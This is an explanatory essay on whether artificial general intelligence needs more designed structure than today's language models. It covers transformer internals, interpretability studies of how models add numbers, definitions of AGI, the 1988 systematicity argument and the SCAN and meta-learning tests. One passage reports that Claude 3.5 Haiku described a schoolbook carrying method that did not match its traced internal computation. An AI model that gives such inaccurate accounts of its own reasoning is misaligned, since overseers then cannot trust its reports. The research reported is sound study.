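# Whether artificial general intelligence needs more explicit internal structure than current language models

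## What explicit structure means, and what a language model already has

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. The closest systems so far are large language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which get their abilities mostly from training on enormous quantities of text. Researchers disagree about whether scaling up this approach will be enough. Some think general intelligence needs parts that people design deliberately, such as a memory, a planner, a set of symbols, or a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Others expect training to produce whatever structure is needed.

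Explicit structure means parts, representations or rules that people design and can identify before training. Learned structure is organisation that a network develops during training and that people have to discover afterwards. The purest form of explicit structure is a symbolic system, a program that works on discrete symbols using rules that depend on how the symbols combine. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, as described in the AI publication Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (July 2026). A neurosymbolic system combines a trained network with symbolic components of this kind.

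### How a transformer works

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The prompt "86 + 15 =" is enough to show how one works.

Ordinary software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the network handles. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so 86 and 15 are one token each and the network can produce their sum, 101, in one step. The software then looks up each token's vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, in a table.

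The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two corrections to each vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the vector at position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the output of attention and *m* the output of the feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between positions. At the equals sign, an attention head multiplies the vector by a trained matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each. The better the query matches the key at "86", the more of the value from "86" the head copies to the equals sign. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. The feed-forward part handles one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies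 the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the equals sign into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole network again for the next one.

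The matrices start out filled with random numbers. During pretraining, a program shows the network real text, takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty of −log *p*. It then adjusts every number in every matrix slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Developers then train the model further, typically on sample answers, then on pairs of answers with a preference marked, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding or proofs, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. After that, the numbers stay fixed while people use the model.

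People chose the tokens, the layers, the attention formula, the training objective, the data and the rewards. Training set the values in the matrices, and nobody wrote instructions for addition. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of its own research, that such models "learn their own strategies to solve problems". A transformer therefore already has explicit structure, but it is thin, because it guarantees that positions can exchange information without specifying what they exchange. The dispute is over whether general intelligence needs more than this.

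### One sum, four places for structure

Structure that helps a language model add 86 and 15 can be in the network's wiring, its learned representations, the text it writes, or the software around it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the route that such sums take through GPT-J, an older model with 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an answer. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' total contribution. The model learned this route during training, within an architecture that its designers had chosen. Designers who wanted more explicit structure could build an adder into the network. The fixed number of layers also limits how many steps the model can carry out in a row before it has to produce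 an answer.

The learned representations are stranger. Llama does not hold 86 as an 8 and a 6. It holds the number as positions on several circles, as Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains (Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes, by examining and altering its internal activity). On a circle of period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, so adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles. On the circle of period 10, 86 lies six tenths of the way round and 15 lies five tenths. Together they make one full turn and one tenth, which gives a last digit of 1. Here is the whole sum in remainders:

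| Period of the circle | 86 | 15 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 86 | 15 | 1 |

Every circle ends at 1, which is correct for both 1 and 101, so the circles alone can't distinguish the two. The missing hundred may come from a straight-line component that Kantamneni and Tegmark found alongside the circles, which tracks a number's rough size. Llama must get the hundred from somewhere, because it answered 98% of all sums of two numbers below 100 correctly, and nearly half of those sums come to 100 or more.

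The same ambiguity appeared in an experiment. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the adder in 28 neurons of Llama's layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward part, and found that the model reuses it for months, weekdays and hours. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", which is month 14 if you keep counting past December. When they copied activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. They suggest this is because questions about months never need a hundreds place.

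These tests are causal, so they are better evidence than a plot of circles, but they don't give a full account. The team had to amplify the circles about tenfold to steer the answers by hand, and Goodfire calls its own explanation "compelling, but incomplete". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb, rather than with one general procedure. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on its Transformer Circuits Thread, found something in between. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another looked up that a 6 and a 9 give a final 5, and the two combined to give 95. Whichever description turns out best, the models learned this structure without anyone building it in, and it took specialists to find it.

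A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which developers call a chain of thought. For 86 + 15, the steps might be "6 + 5 is 11, write 1 and carry 1; 8 + 1 + 1 is 10; the answer is 101." Each written step becomes input for the next pass through the network, so the text serves as working memory. Column addition is a symbolic procedure that people invented and can check line by line, but the model learned it from text and wasn't programmed with it.

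The procedure a model writes down need not match the one it uses internally. When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but researchers had traced a different method inside the model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared written and internal procedures in successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. Simple detectors could read the carries from the internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. Two methods for flipping a carry were much less successful. The better one produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and the other never did. The written working improved with training. When Dalton gave all three versions working from the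 final version, each scored higher than it did with working from the earlier stages. This is only one small model on one kind of problem, but here the later training had a clearer effect on the written working than on the internal record of carries.

The remaining place for explicit structure is outside the network. A model's harness is the ordinary software that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps its files. If the model writes a line of code to add 86 and 15, the harness runs the code and pastes 101 back into the text. The processor's adding circuit, which computes the sum, is explicit structure in the fullest sense, since engineers specified every step. Most people who use a chatbot in late 2026 are using a model and a harness together. Whether that combination already counts as a neurosymbolic system depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. Much of the argument about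 "language models" goes wrong because one side means the network alone and the other means the whole product.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI needs more explicit structure may mean that general intelligence is impossible without it. Fortune (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who left Meta in 2025 to build world models, as saying "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs". Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that producing truly new ideas will take a language model joined to a "symbolic procedure". LeCun and Cao are asking for different things. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander observes that LeCun would keep deep learning and drop language models, whereas the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants deep learning combined with something else. LeCun's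 world model would learn from video, so people would design the system to include a world model, but its contents would still come from training.

It is hard to establish that AGI needs more explicit structure, because later models may succeed where current ones fail. Even if AGI does need it, that would not necessarily put AGI far away, as readers often assume, because the required breakthrough could come soon. Alexander estimates a one-in-four chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, using the crude rule of thumb that the wait for the next breakthrough will resemble the time since the last.

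A different claim is that explicit structure lets a system reach general intelligence with less training. The usual example is human learning. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while the system in Waymo's self-driving cars has driven more than 200 million miles. Built-in structure could narrow that gap by giving the learner an inductive bias, which is a preference for some generalisations over others before it has seen the data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, adds a mathematical argument. The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem, so better performance always depends on assumptions about the problems at hand.

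That much is sound, but training can supply the assumptions. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that models trained from scratch on addition alone formed only part of the circular code and were less accurate. Giving such a model the token vectors of a pretrained model rescued its performance. Training on general text had produced a useful bias about numbers that nobody had designed. It took a great deal of text to do so, so the earlier claim about cost still holds as a claim about how much data is needed.

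The last claim is that explicit structure makes the result easier to understand. An engineer can read an if-then rule, or the line of code that computes 86 + 15. Explaining the 28 neurons in Llama took a research team and a series of causal tests, and the explanation is still incomplete. But readable parts don't make the rest of the system readable. A harness's log records which tool the model called, but not why. This claim is independent of the other two, because someone can expect plain scaling to reach AGI and still wish that people would build it another way.

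### What would count as general

None of this can be settled for "general intelligence" at large, because the term has several definitions that measure different things.

Some definitions of AGI measure breadth. Google DeepMind's "levels" scheme requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that current systems have reached the scheme's "emerging" level but not its "competent" level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which is unsurprising because their numerical weights stay fixed after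 training. Of the ten abilities, this one gives designers the strongest reason to add a part, but a zero doesn't show that the addition must be radical. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* uses the same list and sorts the gaps by whether they call for routine engineering, an ordinary breakthrough or a change of paradigm.

The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. His reason, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, is that a system with enough training data can become skilled without any general ability to reason. Under his definition, knowledge that designers build in counts as a prior, so a system that starts out with the answer to a class of puzzles earns little credit for solving them.

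OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tools count in full on this definition, because an employer doesn't care whether the competence is in the network or the harness. LeCun treats competence in the physical world as central. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he lists lasting memory, planning and world models learned from sensory input. A model that has only handled text fails that test almost by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out of their definition.

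Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family gave no result without data on whether AI was replacing workers. The scoring is one author's, but public argument has followed the same pattern. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues), published in *Nature* in February 2026, answered yes. Marcus objected in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks is not generality. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president Greg Brockman welcomed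 reporters to "the AGI era" and, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang, who also declared that AGI had arrived, named a definition or a test. On one existing test, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

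LeCun would rather drop the word "general". The Decoder reports that he called the concept "complete BS" because human intelligence is itself specialised, and that DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis means that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, so people can do only a small fraction of the possible tasks. Both claims can be true, so LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks, and argue that this favours world models. This measure is reasonable, but the preference for world models needs separate evidence, since a language model that adapted just as fast would pass the same test.

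## Can a neural network combine known parts in new ways? The argument of 1988 and its tests

Adapting quickly to a new task usually means combining things one already knows. A child who has just learned to skip can skip backwards without another lesson. Advocates of explicit structure have argued for decades that symbolic systems gain this ability almost automatically and that neural networks don't. Unlike much of the dispute, this claim has led to controlled experiments.

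### Symbols as a requirement for intelligence

The general form of the claim dates from 1976, when Newell and Simon set out the "physical symbol system hypothesis" in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a setting in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process that the system can carry out. Any symbol may stand for anything, and the number of expressions has no practical limit. All general-purpose computers come close to fitting this description.

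The hypothesis is that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be as generally intelligent as a human, and "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, which is also a broad claim about what something is made of that evidence could overturn.

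The words "on analysis" leave open where the symbols come from. If training produced a network that stored and rearranged symbols internally, Newell and Simon would have to count it as a physical symbol system, even though nobody had designed the symbols. So their hypothesis favours explicit structure over learned structure only if there is also a reason to think that networks lack symbols.

### The argument of 1988

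The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered such a reason in 1988. Their target was connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units, each of which adds up the activity it receives over weighted connections. Today's language models descend from those networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that such networks can represent things. What they denied was that the representations have parts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

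1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements. Each part means about the same thing in both, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no parts of this kind.
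5. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where one describes its thoughts.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. A learner could memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of most animals. They were willing to bet that if you can teach an animal to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, you can also teach it to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They called a mind with such gaps "punctate" and held that no such minds exist.

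The fourth premise is that the labels in a network diagram are there only for the reader. A unit labelled "John loves the girl" has no part that stands for John, only a level of activity and connections to other units. A network can therefore have this unit without having one for "the girl loves John". It can also have a connection that leads from "P and Q and R" to "P" without having one that leads from "P and Q" to "P", because nothing in the network represents the logical form that the two inferences share.

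Fodor and Pylyshyn set aside the older argument that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, which only a system of rules could produce from finite means, because connectionists could reply that no one ever understands more than a finite number. They argued instead from systematicity, which requires only the observation that people who understand one sentence also understand its rearrangements.

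### Four sentences, stored two ways

A tiny language makes the argument easier to assess. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a group of minds whose language has two names, *a* and *b*, one relation, *R*, and exactly four sentences. If *R* means "saw", *aRb* means that *a* saw *b*. A mind could store the language as a list:

$$aRa,\quad aRb,\quad bRa,\quad bRb$$

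Or it could store a rule that says a sentence is a name, then *R*, then a name:

$$S \rightarrow T\,R\,T, \qquad T \rightarrow a \mid b$$

With two choices for each name, the rule gives 2 × 2 = 4 sentences. The two minds behave identically, but the one with the list could more easily have lacked a sentence. Removing *bRa* from the list leaves a valid list of three, while removing it from the rule requires adding an exception. If the language gains a third name, *c*, the rule gives nine sentences, while the list needs five new entries, any of which could be missing. So if every speaker has all four sentences, the rule explains why, while the list makes it look like a coincidence. Goodale and Mascarenhas's point is about explanation. A brain might well use the list, which they say is probably the most efficient way to store a language this small.

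The 1988 argument distinguishes behaving systematically from explaining systematicity, which later work often confuses. A system behaves systematically if it handles *bRa* whenever it handles *aRb*, and a theory explains systematicity if it gives a reason why such systems never have gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, and said that one might even implement a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement a program. They also foresaw that a connectionist could simply decide to give every network with an *aRb* unit a *bRa* unit too, but they replied that the connectionist would still have to explain what mechanism enforces this in nature. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise treats the 1988 challenge as one about representations.

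Critics have disputed both what the argument says about networks and what it says about symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so the fourth premise was wrong about the field. Paul Smolensky, for example, combined a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but none of the reversals, such as "Mary loves John". The machine lacks systematicity even though it builds its sentences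 from parts that keep their meanings.

Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that one can contrive a machine like this, but reply that its rules have to be more complicated, because they must sort names into those that may come first and those that may come last. Symbolic systems are therefore systematic by default. The reply is right about simplicity, but it weakens the conclusion.

On this version of the argument, symbols make systematicity the simplest outcome but not an inevitable one. Eponon and colleagues conclude that neither architecture guarantees it. They compare techniques such as chain of thought to the extra assumptions Ptolemy needed to keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun. They propose separate modules for reasoning, purpose and memory, but so far only as a conceptual framework.

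The 1988 argument is also about human minds, and a machine could be generally intelligent without a mind like ours. The part that applies to AI is the prediction that a network that learns from examples will fail on some cases a rule would cover, and will need more examples to handle them.

### SCAN: one new verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested that prediction on the networks of the time. They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands from a vocabulary of 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left" means LTURN LTURN JUMP. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time and updated a running summary. Lake and Baroni trained each of 180 designs on some of the commands and tested it on others.

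How well the networks did depended almost entirely on how the test commands differed from the training commands:

| What was new in the test | Best design for that test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Longer action sequences (24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22) | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
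| Combinations with "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The random test shows that the networks weren't simply memorising. After training on only 4% of the commands, the best overall design got about 93% of the rest right. But in the "jump" test, a network that had learned to carry out "run twice", "walk twice" and "jump" almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly.

The network may have handled "turn left" better than "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so training included examples of how it combines with other actions. JUMP occurred only with the bare command. Inside the network, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "jump" scored only 0.15, so what the network had learned about running and looking did not transfer to jumping.

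One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", and it is hard to imagine a person who could do the first but not the second.

The "jump" test is arguably unfair, because people already know that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, whereas the network had no evidence of it. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. The network's accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32, so it could learn the pattern, but gradually. A small translation experiment gave a similar result. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy". It translated all eight for "tired", which had appeared in training in 80 different constructions.

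*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested only new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and the networks still failed to learn the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study in which convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones. But the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

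### The case for building in the missing parts

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract rules with variables, such as

$$\text{translate}(x\ \text{twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\ \text{translate}(x)$$

Once a system has this rule, "jump" can take the place of *x* and no further learning is necessary.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus argued for built-in structure on the grounds that a mind needs operations over variables, which apply to any value whether or not it appeared in training. His best-known example is a network trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it still puts a 0 at the end, because the unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training. A person who sees the same examples concludes that the output equals the input. In a 2018 critical appraisal of deep learning,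 Marcus also objected that it needs large amounts of data and transfers poorly to new situations, and he recommended combining it with symbolic systems.

Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued more broadly in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines should build causal models of the world, start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and learn new concepts by combining old ones. They also wanted machines to learn how to learn, so that practice on earlier tasks makes later ones easier.

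SCAN supports part of this. It shows that recurrent networks with ordinary training did not acquire Marcus's variables, even from data that illustrated the rules many times. This does not prove that people have to build the variables in. Lake and Baroni listed two broad remedies. One was to add structure, such as a module for each modifier or a separate memory for variables. The other, which they pursued, was to train a network on many different problems governed by similar rules. Marcus has kept to adding structure. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still see neurosymbolic systems as the most promising route to robust reasoning.

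### Learning to combine

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. In one version, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE. Three other words are functions:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
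- "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the part before "kiki" gives GREEN RED GREEN and the part after it gives BLUE. Swapping them gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. The learner sees 14 examples, without being told any of these rules, and has to work out the answers to 10 new instructions. Another colour word, "zup", appears only on its own in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN.

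Lake and Baroni gave this task to a small but otherwise standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. The network received the examples and the new instruction together as one string and had to produce the circles. Because "dax" might be a colour in one episode and a function in the next, the network could not rely on a memorised meaning and had to learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni call this procedure meta-learning for compositionality. After training, they froze the network's numbers and tested it on a grammar held back from training.

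The same architecture without this training got nothing right in ten attempts. With it, the best run answered every instruction correctly when it gave its most probable response. Lake and Baroni also compared people with a version that sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities:

| | People (25) | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct on outputs longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
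| Share of errors that translate each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks, partly because Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a typical human error 20% of the time during training, a rate they chose to match human accuracy. On this task, a symbolic model that started with the right grammar and made the same kinds of error also predicted people's answers about as well. The network had a clear advantage only in a separate task, in which people guessed the meanings of instructions without any examples.

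The improvement on SCAN is stronger evidence. The error rate on the "jump" test fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22% with Lake and Baroni's method. They shuffled the meanings of words such as "jump", "walk" and "left" between episodes but kept the meanings of "twice", "and" and other function words fixed. People had to decide which words to shuffle, so the training material contained some of the designers' knowledge of the language's structure, even though the network had no symbolic parts.

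However, the network's error rate was 100% on SCAN's test of longer sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method does not handle forms of generalisation that the network has not practised, but they still presented the work as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

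### The retests

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that refuting the 1988 argument would require a training method that reliably produces networks with the right abilities. Such a method would supply the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing. A single network with those abilities would not be enough, because the 1988 argument allows networks to implement symbolic systems.

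Woydt and colleagues found two reasons for doubt. Lake and Baroni checked the network on 200 grammars during development, and 179 of these had a combination of functions that also occurred in training, if one ignores which word or colour goes with which role. The network could therefore have memorised patterns of functions and learned only to fill in the labels. It also answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of instructions correctly on its three worst grammars. On the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". These three are the extremes of a large set, so they show only that the network is unreliable on some grammars.

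In June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version that had trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes could not have been copied from human ones. They looked for failures at three levels.

Within one grammar, a systematic learner that understands an instruction should understand others built from the same words. The network had seemed perfectly systematic when tested on ten instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original examples, generated 100 new instructions at random, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

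Goodale and Mascarenhas closely examined the network's failure on one instruction. In the vocabulary above, with "zup" meaning YELLOW, the instruction is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", and the correct answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network gave this answer in only 46% of trials, yet it succeeded on "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which has the same form. Goodale and Mascarenhas liken this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the easier instruction is six yellow circles, and a network that puts the parts in the wrong order still gets it right. This makes the success on that instruction less informative and the contrast with the failure less strange. Some of the wrong answers to the harder instruction also fit another way of grouping the words, and counting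 those as correct raises the score from 46% to 70%.

The pairing of words with colours is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect accuracy. Yet for the same difficult instruction, accuracy was 62% when the word that appeared only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. When the two shuffled the examples, overall accuracy rose from 46% to 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still only 41%. The order of the examples shouldn't matter either, so the improvement is also a sign of fragility.

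Goodale and Mascarenhas tested other rules by changing the number in "repeat three times". In training, every function had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less well as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat it nine times, or even once, which only requires giving back the input. This failure is very close to Marcus's example from 2001. Outside the training range, the network could not even copy an answer that appeared among its examples. When they trained new networks without functions of length four, those networks could not reliably handle four, despite practising with three and five.

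The failures across rules are the most damaging, because they are hard to explain as an unusual reading of an ambiguous instruction. They fit Lake and Baroni's own statement that the method works only for problems like those in training, but not the claim to have met the 1988 challenge. Nobody has yet given these new instructions to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, which is hard to dispute for repeating a colour once or nine times. It is less obvious for the long instructions, since people missed about a fifth of the original ones.

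### From a small transformer to a large one

The retested network is thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, has a vocabulary of eight words, and was trained on a single family of puzzles, so its particular failures are weak evidence about a large language model. For example, it failed at nine repetitions because its training examples had at most eight, whereas ordinary text and code contain repetitions of many lengths.

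The small network was not systematic, which shows that its architecture does not guarantee systematicity. Large language models use the same basic architecture, so any systematicity they have must come from training, and it may have gaps where the training was thin. The retest also shows that behavioural testing, which judges a model only by its outputs for chosen inputs, can make a patchy ability look complete if the list of test items is short.

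Direct evidence about large models is mixed and mostly old. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a preliminary experiment from Lake and Baroni's 2023 work, in which GPT-4, now several generations out of date, got 58% on the coloured-circle task. Eponon and colleagues cite work by Hosseini and others in which models that could solve competition mathematics failed on questions that chained two primary-school problems. That result also predates the models of late 2026. Eponon and colleagues also use SCAN as evidence about modern systems, which is a mistake, because the original failures were in recurrent networks and a standard transformer had nearly solved the "jump" test by 2023.

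*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes the opposite view, finding more positive evidence for compositional abilities in large language models than in earlier networks. It also points out that people follow rules imperfectly too. They use shortcuts and differ from one another, so a network that has practised symbolic tasks may describe human thinking better than a pure system of rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that occasional errors don't show that a person lacks the underlying ability. For example, someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a man of that name.

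That answer has some force for a theory of the human mind. It matters less for AGI, because most definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do rather than why it can do it. A fair test of a current model would use words and rules invented after its training, vary their length and arrangement widely, and give people the same items. It would also need to separate answers the model gives immediately from those it works out in writing, since writing down each step lets a model apply a rule one piece at a time.

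Even a perfect score would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. A large model might succeed because it has stored a vast number of patterns, or because training has given it reusable parts, like the small group of neurons that Llama uses to add both numbers and months. Researchers can only find out which by examining the model's internal workings. If it has reusable parts, it could be an implementation of a symbolic system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said a network might be, except that nobody would have designed the symbols.

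## From hand-written knowledge to general methods that scale (1984 to 2026)

People can also put symbols and rules into a machine by hand, and much of AI worked this way before neural networks became dominant. MYCIN, a 1970s program that used doctors' rules to diagnose bacterial infections, was an early expert system. Such systems store a specialist's rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies them. In a blind evaluation, specialists rated MYCIN's treatment advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's doctors.

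### A small rule base

Suppose a bank wants to catch insider trading. It starts with three facts: Ann once sat next to Bo, Ann has access to a secret merger plan, and Bo has bought shares in the company. Someone then writes three rules:

1. If *x* sat next to *y*, then *x* and *y* know each other.
2. If *x* and *y* know each other and *x* has access to a secret, then *y* has access to it.
3. If *x* has access to a company's secret and buys its shares, flag the purchase.

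The inference engine looks for facts that match the "if" part of a rule. With Ann as *x* and Bo as *y*, rule 1 adds the fact that they know each other. Rule 2 adds that Bo has access to the plan, and rule 3 flags the purchase. The rules work for any other pair of names without further training, because *x* and *y* are variables of the kind Marcus wanted. The engine can also print every step it took.

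Now suppose Ann and Bo sat next to each other on a flight. Rule 1 still applies, so someone has to add an exception for aeroplanes, then one for cinemas, and then an exception to the exception for commuters who share a row every morning. If Ann and Bo are cousins who never shared a desk, no rule applies and the program misses the case. Rule 2 is worse because it passes the secret from Bo to everyone Bo knows, and then to everyone they know, until the program suspects far too many people. Each repair is easy, but nobody can list all the necessary repairs in advance.

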